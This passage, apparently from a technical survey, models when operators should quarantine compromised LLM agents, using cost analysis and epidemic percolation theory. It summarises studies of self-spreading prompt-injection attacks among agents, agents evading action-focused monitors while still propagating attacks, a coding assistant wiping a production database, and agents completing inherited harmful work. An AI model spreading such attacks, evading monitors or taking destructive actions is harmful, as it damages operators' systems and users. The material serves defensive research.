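Quarantine also stalls the agents that depend on the isolated one. AWS recommends building a fallback path into each workflow for when an agent disappears. The damage is greatest when everything depends on one component. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an automated investigator of security alerts, lists quarantining the main DNS server as a catastrophic error. Nobody seems to have measured how much work a group of language-model agents loses when an operator isolates a healthy member.

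The closest evidence concerns agents that become suspicious of one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them instructions designed to cause an explosion. Adding a general warning about suspicious messages to every agent's instructions raised the share of runs without an explosion from 77% to 87%. In a separate test, the warning also cut the agents' acceptance of unusual but harmless requests from 87% to 52%. Giving each agent a false memory of having refused a malicious request and warned the others prevented an explosion in 90% of runs, with no loss of cooperation. It is therefore worth looking for defences that reduce cooperation less before deciding how much of it to give up. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents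 work together.

An agent stopped partway through a transaction may have charged a customer without placing the order. AWS advises saving an agent's pending operations before revoking its credentials, and the system in *SENTINEL-RL* has to write a script for undoing each action it proposes. Saved state makes a half-finished transaction easier to repair, but the harm from interrupting it depends on the transaction, and there is no general figure for that harm.

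Operators can also lose redundancy. If two agents check each other's work and one is quarantined, the other continues unchecked. A count of completed tasks doesn't include this loss, which also seems to be unmeasured. It matters most when an operator isolates several agents at once, because removing the second of two backups does far more harm than removing the first.

Staff time is easier to estimate. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) puts manual inspection at 10 to 20 minutes for each alarm from software that looks for bugs in code. At that rate, the 165 healthy agents flagged in the fleet of 1,000 would take 28 to 55 hours to clear. This is probably a low estimate, because an agent's transcript may take longer to read than code.

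Finally, false quarantines can lead people to ignore alarms, as Axelsson expected. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which is about finding unauthorised agents on company computers, warns that a detector that interrupts users at every software build will lose their trust within a day. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, argue that routine interruptions train users to approve even the most consequential requests. Both claims are plausible, but neither work measures the effect it describes. This harm is hard to fit into the one-agent rule because it affects later decisions. A false quarantine now makes responders slower later, which lowers *e* for every action that depends on them.

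### What waiting costs

A compromised agent left running may copy private data to an attacker or do something irreversible, such as deleting records or sending money. It may also compromise other agents. *H* then has to include the harm those agents do, which depends on the first agent's place in the contact graph.

A leak can grow over hours, so an operator who stops it partway still prevents some of the harm, but a deletion happens all at once. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 case in which a startup's coding assistant wiped a production database during what should have been a routine task, after actions that had all looked harmless. For an agent with that kind of access, nearly all the value of intervening comes before any sign of trouble, which is an argument for restricting in advance what the agent can do.

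*H* should include only future harm. If a compromised agent has already done half of its potential damage, *H* falls from 100 to 50, and no probability of compromise makes isolation the best action. An operator may still isolate the agent to preserve evidence, but that benefit needs a separate value.

Late detection therefore lowers the value of every action. Felicia and colleagues tested monitors on runs of coding agents in which they knew the exact step where the agent began to break its instructions. A monitor with 847 fixed rules caught 86% of the bad runs. But only 23% of those detections came within three steps after the violation began, about what random timing would give, and more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Monitors that judged the meaning of the actions raised timely alerts about four times as often. The runs are cleaner than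 ordinary logs because language models generated them from a catalogue of real incidents. An operator who takes *e* from a test of overall detection will still overestimate it, because such a test counts alerts on the last step, which are too late to avert anything.

There seems to be no published estimate of *H* for compromised agents. Ulvila and Gaffney noted in 2003 that companies were reluctant to share what intrusions had cost them. They suggested using industry surveys to find a plausible range, then working through the steps of recovery in one's own organisation. Lee and colleagues warned that attempts to put a figure on everything usually mislead, so they used a relative scale. An attacker who gains full control of a machine does damage of 100, and responding costs 40 to 60. An attacker who only scans the network does damage of 2, and responding costs 5 to 7. Because responding to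 the scan costs more than the damage, they would only record it. An operator could rank agents in the same way by what each can delete, send or spend.

### When to inspect first

The operator can also inspect the agent before choosing an action. At *p* = 0.3, the best immediate actions in the example are a rate limit and a reset, each with an expected cost of 14. Suppose an inspection could reveal for certain whether the agent was compromised. The operator would isolate it if it was, at a cost of 25, and leave it running if it wasn't, at no cost. The expected cost would then be 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, so inspection is worth up to 14 − 7.5 = 6.5, less any harm done while waiting.

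That last deduction can be large. If the agent keeps running during the inspection and a share *w* of the total harm occurs before the result arrives, the expected cost rises from 7.5 to 7.5 + 28.5*w*. Even a free and perfect inspection is worthwhile only if less than 23% of the harm would occur before the result. Rate-limiting the agent during the inspection raises that threshold to 43%, even after including the full cost of the limit. OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for ruling out a severe alert also limits how much harm can occur during an inspection.

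Real inspections are also imperfect. One that catches 90% of compromised agents and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones would be worth about 4 in the example, rather than 6.5. After a clean result, the agent would still have a 4.3% chance of being compromised, which is enough to justify a rate limit.

An inspection is useful only if some result would change the decision. Suppose an agent has a 1% probability of compromise, and the strongest result a check can give would raise this to 2.9%. The check is useless if the operator would leave the agent running even at 2.9%. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the action is fixed, bad news from a check raises the expected harm and good news lowers it, and the two cancel exactly on average, so the benefit comes only from switching to a different action.

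Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and order a test only in between. In the four-action example, if a perfect inspection costs 3 and takes no time, the operator should inspect agents whose probability of compromise is between 6.7% and 85%. The operator should follow the existing rule of leaving or rate-limiting agents below that range, and isolate agents at once above it.

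Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to agents deciding whether to recheck a stored fact, such as a delivery address, before acting on it. As the possible loss grew, the best choice could change from going ahead to checking, and then to refusing without a check, because an unreliable check can't make a very dangerous action safe enough. In a simulated test, their method spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. Running every available check cost more and still let harmful actions through. In a second environment, the saving was 21%, and the method also blocked a few more safe actions.

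The value of an automated inspector depends on what it replaces. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, language models took 2 to 110 seconds to review alarms that would take a person 10 to 20 minutes, and the best method removed at least 94% of the false alarms. The results were less favourable in *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), where adding a language-model reviewer to an automatic ransomware detector doubled the average cost of analysis and improved a combined measure of accuracy by only 0.004. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 22.8 seconds with the reviewer, up from 0.2. In the smart-home test described earlier, the first bad command was due 7.6 seconds after the alert, so a 22.8-second delay would have been too long.

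### When the costs are unknown

An operator rarely knows *H*, and an attacker can change *p*. Security researchers disagree about what to do in that case. Some would still minimise expected cost using the best available estimates, some would prepare for the worst case, and others would set a limit on false alarms.

Minimizing expected cost uses everything the operator knows, and if the estimates are right, no other rule has a lower average cost over many similar decisions. It can also give reasonable results with fairly bad estimates when mild actions are available. Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and the true harm is 100. An operator who believed the harm was 10 would choose a rate limit, at an expected cost of 22, and one who believed it was 1,000 would choose isolation, at 22.5. The best action has an expected cost of 18. If isolation were the only tool, the operator who underestimated the harm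 would leave the agent running, at an expected cost of 50. Errors matter more when the agent is probably healthy. At *p* = 0.1, the tenfold overestimate leads to isolation at an expected cost of 20.5, when a rate limit would cost 6.

The weakness of expected cost is that an attacker may be able to influence the estimates it depends on. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an intruder can change how often attacks happen, as well as the rates of detection and false alarms. They propose a minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule suits an operator who faces a capable attacker and could not survive a single large loss.

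Taken literally, minimax is far too cautious for a fleet of agents. If an agent is compromised, the four actions cost 100, 42, 28 and 25. Isolation has the lowest of these costs, so minimax means isolating every agent, including those that nobody suspects. This would cost 20,050 for the fleet of 1,000 with 10 compromised agents, twenty times as much as leaving them all running. A variant minimises regret, the gap between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost in hindsight. This would mean resetting every agent, which is milder but still takes no account of the evidence.

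Cárdenas and colleagues avoid this extreme by limiting the attacker to a stated range. If an operator believes that *p* is between 1% and 10%, the worst case is 10%, where a rate limit has the lowest expected cost. Minimax is then the expected-cost rule with a pessimistic estimate of *p*. The result is only as good as the range, and a range wide enough to be safe may again lead to isolating everyone.

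An operator can cap false quarantines without estimating *H* or *p*. The operator decides, for example, to isolate no more than 1% of healthy agents, and sets the detector's threshold by running it on ordinary work. The best arguments for a cap are that operators can measure false positives far more easily than harm, and that it protects staff and users from too many alarms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, built a monitor of this kind to stop coding agents that were going to fail. It learns combinations of warning signs, such as repeating an earlier action and getting an error. Evidence against a run grows at each step where the signs appear and shrinks where they don't, and the monitor intervenes when the total reaches a level set by the permitted rate of false stops. In their test, it reduced the text processed by the model by 34% and stopped 13.6% of the runs that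 needed no intervention. Chen and colleagues prove limits on false stops, but only if future runs resemble the ones the monitor learned from, which attackers have every reason to prevent.

A cap also ignores what the operator gives up to stay within it, which is why Ulvila and Gaffney object to fixed false-alarm targets. When isolation is the only tool, the example's threshold of 21% requires a likelihood ratio of about 26 at 1% prevalence. If prevalence rises to 50%, the operator should isolate any agent without good evidence that it is healthy. A cap of 1% would leave the detector's threshold unchanged and so prevent most of the necessary quarantines during an outbreak.

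The rules can be combined. Wang and colleagues let an agent act only if the expected loss is acceptable and the probability of a serious loss is below a fixed limit. An operator could similarly use expected cost for most agents, with estimates of *p* and *H* near the high end of the plausible range, and a strict limit on *p* for the few agents that could cause an intolerable loss. A cap makes most sense as a limit on what software may do without human approval. When automatic isolations reach the cap, a person should decide whether to continue, because the cause may be a faulty detector or a real outbreak. If the system stopped isolating agents at that point, an attacker could trigger enough false alarms to reach the cap and then begin the real attack.

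## How compromise spreads and how much isolation stops it

The harm *H* from leaving a compromised agent running depends on how far the compromise spreads. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that each compromised agent converts while most agents are clean. If R is below 1, outbreaks die out and *H* stays fairly close to the harm one agent can do. If R is above 1, a single missed agent can lead to hundreds more compromised agents. Operators can use percolation theory to get a first estimate of R and of how many agents they would have to isolate to bring it below 1.

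### Percolation

Percolation takes its name from water seeping through porous stone. Percolation models treat each channel between neighbouring pores as open or blocked at random. If few channels are open, the water fills a small pocket and stops. Once the share of open channels passes a critical value, the pockets join and the water can cross the whole stone.

Compromise spreads through a contact graph much as a disease does. Let *T* be the chance that a compromised agent converts a given neighbour before somebody stops it. If we keep each link in the graph with probability *T* and erase the others, the outbreak eventually reaches all the agents still connected to the first compromised agent, and no others. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* (Newman, 2002) showed that this procedure gives the final size of an outbreak exactly for a large class of disease models.

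When *T* is low, the remaining links connect the agents into small groups, and an outbreak can't leave the group where it started. When *T* is high enough, one group contains a large share of all the agents. The percolation threshold separates these two cases. Isolating an agent removes it and all its links from the graph, so isolating enough agents takes the network below the threshold even if *T* stays the same.

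*T* is the probability that a compromised agent converts a linked agent at some point while it stays compromised. If conversions along a link happen at a rate *r* and the agent stays compromised for a time τ, then T = 1 − e^(−rτ). Reducing contact or stopping the agent sooner lowers *T*.

### Calculating R

Let *k* be the number of links an agent has. Newman derives the critical value of *T* at which large outbreaks become possible, and dividing *T* by that value gives R:

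R = T × (mean of k² − mean of k) / (mean of k)

Suppose that 90 agents have 2 links each, 10 agents have 20 links each, and *T* is 0.2. The mean of *k* is 3.8 and the mean of k² is 43.6, so R = 0.2 × 39.8 / 3.8, or about 2.1.

Compromise spreads along links, and the ten hubs hold 200 of the 380 link ends. A link therefore leads to a hub 53% of the time, and each hub reached this way has 19 other links that can pass the compromise on. Multiplying the average number of links by *T* gives 0.76, which would suggest that every outbreak will die out, but that figure is correct only for a first agent chosen at random. It is too low for the agents compromised after it.

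Even with R at 2.1, most outbreaks in this network would stay small. Newman's equations give a 26% chance that one compromised agent, chosen at random, starts a large outbreak. A large outbreak would reach about 26% of the agents, including 88% of the hubs and 19% of the others. (The chance and the overall share are always equal in Newman's model.) *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* corrects the model to allow for a node being more likely to infect all its neighbours the longer it stays infectious. The correction changes the chance that a large outbreak starts but not the threshold or the size of large outbreaks, so the threshold and size are safer to rely on.

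### How many agents to isolate at random

If an operator isolates a random share *f* of the agents before the compromise spreads, the remaining agents lose that share of their contacts on average. R falls to R × (1 − f), so getting it below 1 requires:

f > 1 − 1/R

Isolating about 52 of the 100 agents would only reduce R from 2.1 to almost exactly 1, where chains of infection can still be long. Isolating 60 would reduce the average outbreak to about 2.9 agents, counting the first, and isolating 75 would reduce it to 1.4.

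In the earlier cost example, isolating an agent cost 20 and a compromised agent did harm of 100, so isolating 52 agents would cost about as much as the harm done by ten compromised agents. Random isolation is mainly useful as a benchmark for better methods, such as removing the hubs first, which takes far fewer isolations. The operator could also leave every agent running and reduce *T* from 0.2 to below 0.095, perhaps by making agents harder to convert.

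### When links run one way

The formula above assumes that every link runs both ways. For one-way links, let k_in be the number of agents that can influence a given agent, and k_out the number that it can influence. Then:

R = T × (mean of k_in × k_out) / (mean of k_in)

*A Comparative Analysis of Influenza Vaccination Programs* explains that the fraction is the average number of onward links from a node infected through a random link. *Epidemic processes in complex networks (2014)* stresses that the result depends heavily on whether nodes with many incoming links also have many outgoing ones.

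R can be much higher when the agents that read from many others also write to many. Suppose that ten of 100 agents read from 20 others and write to 20, while the other 90 read from two and write to two. With *T* at 0.2, R is 2.3. If the roles are split so that ten agents read from 20 and write to two, another ten read from two and write to 20, and the remaining 80 still read from two and write to two, the network has the same number of links but R is only 0.59. An agent that summarises reports from 20 others for one manager is therefore much less dangerous than one that reads from 20 agents and also sends them instructions.

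The direction in which compromise can spread also affects what isolation can achieve. *Degree dependent transmission rates in epidemic processes (2021)* distinguishes nodes that can start an epidemic from those that can catch one. An agent that reads outside email and assigns work, but reads nothing from other agents, can start an outbreak without being at risk from one. An agent that only writes final reports for people can catch a compromise from other agents but can't pass it on to them. Isolating it may prevent the harm it would do itself, but won't protect any other agent.

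### Where the formula goes wrong

Newman's formula assumes a very large, unchanging network whose links are random apart from the number each node has. It works well under those conditions. In one test on simulated networks of 100,000 nodes, Newman predicted a critical *T* of 0.329, and the simulations gave 0.32. A model in which everyone could meet everyone else predicted 0.558. Networks of agents are usually much smaller and less random.

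In a small network, an outbreak can run out of agents to convert almost immediately. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false answer with one of six Grok 4.3 agents and counted how many neighbours adopted it. They studied an error rather than an attack, but its spread can be calculated in the same way. Over 36 questions, the first agent converted an average of 0.67 others when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. In every network, a third of the agents that received the false answer adopted it. The design largely fixed that share, because the researchers told each agent how reliable its sources were and the agents followed those figures exactly. With five links the average was well above 1, yet in the 12 questions followed to the end, nothing spread beyond the first round because every agent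 that would accept the false answer already had it.

Agents that work together also tend to share contacts. *Network-based analysis of stochastic SIR epidemic models with random and proportionate mixing* warns that percolation formulas of this kind don't apply to such clustered networks. If A converts B and C, the link between B and C can't produce another conversion, but the formula counts it as if it could. The network may also change during an outbreak, as it did when OpenAI's agents made their message board.

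The formula also treats every link as equally strong. An agent with 20 contacts may have to divide a fixed number of messages among them, which makes each link weaker. Niu and colleagues prove that, in their model, adding links then leaves R unchanged. Newman found that large outbreaks become impossible if the chance of transmission falls in proportion to the number of links the sender has. An operator should therefore check the logs to see whether hubs have more total influence than other agents or divide the same amount among more contacts.

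One direct comparison suggests that diagrams of agent networks may predict little about how far an attack spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated an attack on 36 small communities of personal assistants and compared its spread with measures of network structure, such as the average number of contacts and the degree of clustering. Across four models, none of these measures had a correlation above 0.07 with the share of assistants infected. Structure might matter more in a large fleet, because these communities had only 3 to 12 assistants and the attack could in principle reach all of them. Still, the result is a good reason to count the agents an attack actually converts, where possible.

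### What experiments with agents have measured

*Share-Borne AI Virus* counted how many assistants an attack reached in three larger communities. Each community had 30 people, each with an assistant that could reach the other assistants only through shared files. The researchers planted three malicious files in each community and ran it once with each of four models, for up to 60 time steps. The attack reached 60–80% of the assistants when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and 90–100% with the two most susceptible models.

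The estimates of R come from assistants infected in the first 15 steps, when most others were still clean. Each infected an average of 1.3 others when running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 2.1 on Kimi-K2.6 and about 1.6 on each of the other two models. Stopping these outbreaks would have required isolating 24% to 53% of the assistants, according to the random-isolation formula. The estimates are rough because each is based on 19 to 30 early infections. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's average would be 1.4 instead of 2.1.

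Agents varied widely around these averages. Over all 12 runs, 53% of infected assistants infected no one, while the top 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Late infections explain only part of this, since 43% of the assistants infected by step 30 also infected no one. At that 43% rate, three compromised agents in a row would fail to spread the attack about 8% of the time even though R was above 1, so an operator should be careful about drawing conclusions from the first few cases.

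The three assistants that spread the attack most were those whose files had the most readers in their runs. But well-connected assistants were no easier to infect. Among assistants with similar amounts of activity, the attack eventually infected 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others. Connections seem to matter because they let an agent spread the attack further once it is infected, as percolation theory would suggest.

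Some of the spread continued without further action by the agent that started it. In one run, an assistant wrote a file at step 5 that infected 14 others over the next 41 steps. Directly or indirectly, the file caused 22 of the run's 30 infections. Isolating that assistant at step 6 would have prevented little of this unless the operator also withdrew the file. In another run, infections traced to one of the original files stopped for 23 steps, then resumed and reached five more assistants. A quiet period is therefore weak evidence that an outbreak is over.

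Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) project higher values, from 2.0 to 4.2, in *AgentWorm*. They tested a self-copying attack on OpenClaw, a widely used program for running personal agents, in 2,250 separate trials. The attack succeeded in 40% of trials with the most resistant of five models and 84% with the least resistant. To get these values, they assumed that every agent meets five others in each cycle of interaction and multiplied five by the success rate. They did not measure the number of contacts or observe an outbreak among the 40,000 agents in their projection.

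Their figures also cover only one cycle, whereas R covers the whole time an agent is compromised. If operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infected agent lasts about 20 cycles. Zhang and colleagues' second ratio, which accounts for this, ranges from 21 to 32. If operators clean up half of the infected agents per cycle, the same formula gives 1.6 to 2.4, and 37–58% of agents remain infected in the long run. With one contact per cycle instead of five, and an average success rate, the projected outbreak dies out. Zhang and colleagues measured actual spread on a smaller scale, in 90 test chains of up to five agents in a row. The attack travelled an average of 3.0 to 4.8 steps, depending on how it was transmitted.

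*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and instructions that agents persuade one another to adopt and pass on. In one experiment, the researchers put an infected agent into a team of six working on a shared coding project. The idea spread much less when the infected agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass it on. In another experiment, an infected agent met a clean one, and the researchers then wiped both agents' conversations, though each agent could keep files between meetings. If the clean agent had become infected, it went on to meet another clean one, for up to ten rounds.

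Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that if each meeting converts an agent with probability *p*, the idea tends to spread when infected agents meet more than 1/p others. They had refined some instructions to spread well, and for these *p* was about 0.5 after the first round, so roughly two meetings per infected agent would be enough. Susceptibility varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

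In the same study, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune, and some warned agents persuaded infected ones to delete the message. In percolation terms, the warning reduced *T* almost to zero without isolating any agents. Peigné and colleagues found that a general warning also made agents refuse harmless requests, so this one may too. On a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message, the same methods failed to produce a message that kept spreading. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread such messages on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

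In RogueHandoff-20, a test by Wu and colleagues at Tencent, agents that inherited unfinished harmful work did harm in 40–95% of cases. They define R as the number of handoffs a compromised agent makes multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the strategy and passes it on, but say they measured neither. If every agent that did harm also passed the strategy on, 1.1 to 2.5 handoffs per agent would be enough for sustained spread. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because an agent can act on inherited work without involving other agents.

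RogueHandoff-20 also shows that *T* can depend on what passes along a link. DeepSeek V4 Flash did harm in 85% of cases when it received the full history, which ended with a harmful action ready to run. It did none when it received only the first quarter, half or three-quarters. Removing pending actions from handoffs might therefore reduce *T* considerably. But with a partial history, DeepSeek always ran out of time or left the task unresolved, so the absence of harm doesn't show that it detected the danger.

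Wu and colleagues' audit of supposedly separate test runs may contain the most important finding for estimating R. Besides the shared network described earlier, they found a scoring system in which different attempts at a task used the same workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's results. Shared storage like this can connect runs that take place at different times, and leaving it out of a contact graph can make the estimate of R much too low. Suppose 100 agents have no planned links, but all of them can read from and write to one forgotten service. If a compromised agent has a 20% chance of contaminating the service, and the contaminated service then has a 20% chance of converting each of the other 99, the first compromised agent converts about four others on average.

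### Why the values of R differ

The published values measure different things:

| Study | What the researchers measured | What they assumed | Resulting R |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Infections traced in 12 simulated runs | Users' schedule of file sharing | 1.3–2.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Success of single attacks | Five contacts per cycle and the rate of clean-up | 2.0–4.2 per cycle; 21–32 in total with 5% clean-up |
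| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Conversions per meeting | Number of meetings left open | Above 1 if agents meet more than about two others |
| Wu and colleagues | Harm after inheriting unsafe work | Number of handoffs left open | None given |
| Niu and colleagues | False answers adopted by neighbours | Reliability of each source | 0.67–1.67 |

Most of the gap between 1.3 and 32 comes from assumptions about contact and clean-up. The chance that a contact converts an agent varies much less. It was 69–100% when assistants in the smaller communities of *Share-Borne AI Virus* read an infected file, and 40–84% in Zhang and colleagues' trials. But only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read in those communities carried the attack, so low exposure limited the spread more than resistance did.

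An operator should therefore estimate R for its own fleet rather than take it from any of these studies. The operator can count real contacts in the logs and estimate the chance of conversion by exposing test copies of the agents to known attacks. Both numbers need updating when the operator changes the model, the tools or the way agents share files.

### Missed and late detections

Isolating an agent prevents only the conversions that it hasn't yet caused, and the operator can isolate only the agents that the detector finds. Recall is another name for the detector's true positive rate, and its effect on R is:

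R after isolation = R × (1 − recall × share of transmission still to come)

With R at 2.1, this gives:

| Recall | Isolated at once | After a fifth of transmission | After half of transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.42 | 1.05 |

Isolation contains the outbreak only if the detector's recall, multiplied by the share of transmission still to come when the operator acts, exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is again 52%. With a recall of 0.8, isolation works after a fifth of the transmission but not after half, when even a perfect detector would be too late. If the detector catches only half of the compromised agents, even instant isolation fails.

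This formula assumes the operator isolates all detected agents at the same stage. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* gives a more general version, which adds up the transmission at each moment after infection, weighted by the chance that nobody has detected the case yet. False alarms also reduce R, because compromised agents can't convert healthy agents that are isolated. If the detector flags one in six healthy agents and the operator isolates those agents from the start, R falls from 1.26 to 1.05. Isolating healthy agents is an inefficient way to reduce spread, but the formula leaves out its effect and so slightly understates how much mass isolation reduces R.

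To use the formula, an operator needs to know how quickly agents pass on a compromise. In the larger communities of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a quarter of onward infections happened within 7 time steps and half within 10. With Kimi-K2.6's R of 2.1 and a recall of 0.8, isolating assistants after 10 steps would leave R at about 1.27, so the outbreak would still grow. Isolating them after 7 would leave R at 0.85, and the outbreak would shrink. Both estimates are optimistic, because some of the later infections came from files that the assistant had already written, and isolating the assistant would not stop those.

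Epidemiologists reached a similar conclusion about human diseases. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) examines when health services can stop an outbreak by isolating people with symptoms and tracing and quarantining their contacts. According to *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19*, the 2004 paper identified three important quantities: R, the average time between one infection and the next, and the share of transmission that happens before symptoms or without them. Fraser and colleagues concluded that SARS and smallpox are easier to control this way than HIV and pandemic influenza. Smallpox is more transmissible than HIV, so R alone doesn't determine whether isolation works. People with HIV can pass it on for years before they have obvious symptoms.

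According to *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases*, if more than 1/R of transmission comes from people without clear symptoms, isolating only those with clear symptoms can't control the outbreak, even if the isolation is perfect and immediate. At an R of 2.1, that limit is 48%.

An agent may spread a compromise without showing any sign that the detector can see. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the commands that their attack was meant to run, the harmful actions stopped completely, but agents still passed the attack on in 70% of trials, down from 76%. A monitor that watched only for those actions would have missed all of this spread. Detectors that examine what agents write to memory, files and one another have a better chance of finding infected agents before they infect others.

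Operators also have to allow for uncertainty about R. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* estimated a range of possible values from outbreaks in Toronto, Hong Kong and Singapore. With perfect isolation of patients, the median was below 1, but a quarter of the values were still above 1. The paper concluded that a single control measure might not be enough.

For agents, the requirements rise quickly with R. At an R of 1.3, an operator needs to prevent 23% of transmission, and a detector with a recall of 0.8 makes that possible even after more than two-thirds of the transmission has happened. At an R of 3, the same detector is enough only if the operator acts before about 17% of the transmission has happened. Above an R of 5, the operator can't contain the outbreak with this detector, however quickly they act, because the fifth of compromised agents it misses are enough to keep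 the outbreak growing.

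## Choosing agents by suspicion and position together

An operator who knows the contact graph can stop an outbreak with far fewer isolations than random choice requires. In the earlier network of 100 agents, 10 hubs have 20 links each, 90 agents have 2 links each, and a compromised agent compromises each contact with probability *T* = 0.2. Bringing R below 1 took about 52 isolations when agents were chosen at random, but isolating six of the ten hubs is enough.

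In the formula for R, each running agent with *k* links adds k(k − 1) to the top of the fraction. That is 2 for an ordinary agent and 380 for a hub. The network also happens to have 380 link ends, so with six hubs isolated:

R = 0.2 × (90 × 2 + 4 × 380) / 380 ≈ 0.9

With five hubs isolated, R would still be about 1.1, and with eight it would be 0.5. Each hub contributes 0.2 to R, as much as 190 ordinary agents. This calculation leaves out which agents look suspicious and the work hubs do, and both can change the decision.

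### Choosing by position alone

Epidemiologists and physicists call this approach targeted immunization. In their models, an immunized node can neither catch an infection nor pass it on, so immunizing a node has the same effect on spread as isolating an agent.

The simplest method is degree targeting, in which the operator isolates the agents with the most links first and continues down the ranking until R is below 1. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Immunization of complex networks*, simulated this on a network in which a few nodes had far more links than the rest. Nodes could recover and be infected again, much as an agent can after a reset if it rereads an infected file. Immunizing the best-connected 16% of nodes ended the infection, while random immunization would have had to cover almost every node. In a second network, where nodes had similar numbers of links, both methods had to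 immunize about 38%. An operator should therefore check whether the fleet has hubs before relying on a ranking.

Acquaintance immunization finds hubs without a map of the network. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, describe the steps:

1. Pick a node at random.
2. Pick one of its contacts at random.
3. Immunize the contact, not the first node.
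4. Repeat.

The method works because hubs make up only 10% of the agents in the 100-agent network but have 53% of the link ends. Cohen and colleagues' equations give a threshold of about 13 isolations for this network, six of them hubs. In much larger simulated networks with extreme hubs, the method had to immunize about 25% of nodes. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) reports a refinement that also uses only local information and is almost as efficient as full targeting.

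Cohen and colleagues also expect their method to be harder to manipulate than one that relies on nodes to report their own contacts. A compromised agent could likewise under-report its contacts, so an operator should identify them from network logs or other agents' records.

A third method uses the whole graph, written as a matrix with a row and a column for each agent. An entry is 1 if the two agents are linked and 0 otherwise. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, measures how quickly the number of possible paths grows as the paths get longer. Five agents in a chain have a λ of 1.7. A star, with one agent linked to the other four, has the same number of links but a λ of 2.0. If all five agents are linked to each other, λ is 4.0. When agents can be reinfected, an infection dies out if the infection rate divided by the recovery rate is below 1/λ. If that ratio were 0.3, an infection would die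 out in the star but could persist in the fully linked group.

Tong, Prakash and colleagues (2010), in *On the vulnerability of large graphs*, proposed an algorithm called NetShield for lowering λ with a fixed number of removals. It works as follows:

1. Calculate λ and its eigenvector, which gives each agent *i* a number uᵢ. The number is high for agents whose contacts also have high numbers.
2. Give each agent a score of 2λuᵢ².
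3. Choose the agent with the highest score.
4. Lower the score of each of its contacts *j* by 2uᵢuⱼ, because removing two linked agents partly blocks the same paths.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list is long enough.

*Node Immunization on Large Graphs* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2015) tested it by removing five nodes from a network of 633 internet routing systems. NetShield and a variant that recalculates λ between batches left fewer nodes infected than eight other rules, including degree targeting. Choosing the five nodes with the highest uᵢ did much worse, so the adjustment in step 4 is important. Chen and colleagues estimate that finding the best five nodes among 1,000 by trying every combination would take 2,615 years.

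Collective influence, the fourth method, can find important agents that have few links. Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, score node *i* by looking at the nodes exactly ℓ steps away:

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × sum of (kⱼ − 1) over all nodes j at distance ℓ

If ℓ is 1, an agent linked to three hubs with 20 links each scores 2 × 57 = 114. An agent linked to ten contacts with two links each scores 9 × 10 = 90, so the agent with three links ranks higher. The algorithm removes the top node, lowers its neighbours' link counts by one, recalculates the scores and repeats until the network has broken up. On a network of Twitter users, simpler rankings needed about 50% more removals to break up the network. Many of the hubs were linked to one another, so removing all of them was partly redundant. Like the formula for R, the mathematics assumes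 that the network has few short loops.

| Method | What the operator needs to know | Computing work (n agents, m links, k isolations) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree targeting | Every agent's number of links | Counting and sorting |
| Acquaintance immunization | One contact for each of a few random agents | Almost none |
| NetShield | The whole graph | Grows with m + nk² |
| Collective influence | The graph out to ℓ steps from every agent | Grows with n log n |

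All four are fast enough for a fleet of thousands, so the main difficulty is knowing which agents are linked. These versions also treat every link as two-way. Where links run one way, the agents to look for are in the core of the graph, where every agent can reach every other, directly or indirectly. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, immunizing nodes in this core reduces both the chance of a large outbreak and its size.

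### When some agents are already compromised

Classical immunization protects healthy nodes before an outbreak that could begin anywhere. Quarantine usually starts after the outbreak has begun, when a hub may be far from the infection and a minor agent may be its only route to fifty others. Quarantine also stops an agent from working, whereas a vaccinated person can carry on. Warnings like those Papadopoulos and colleagues tested are closer to a vaccine, because they make an agent harder to compromise while letting it keep working.

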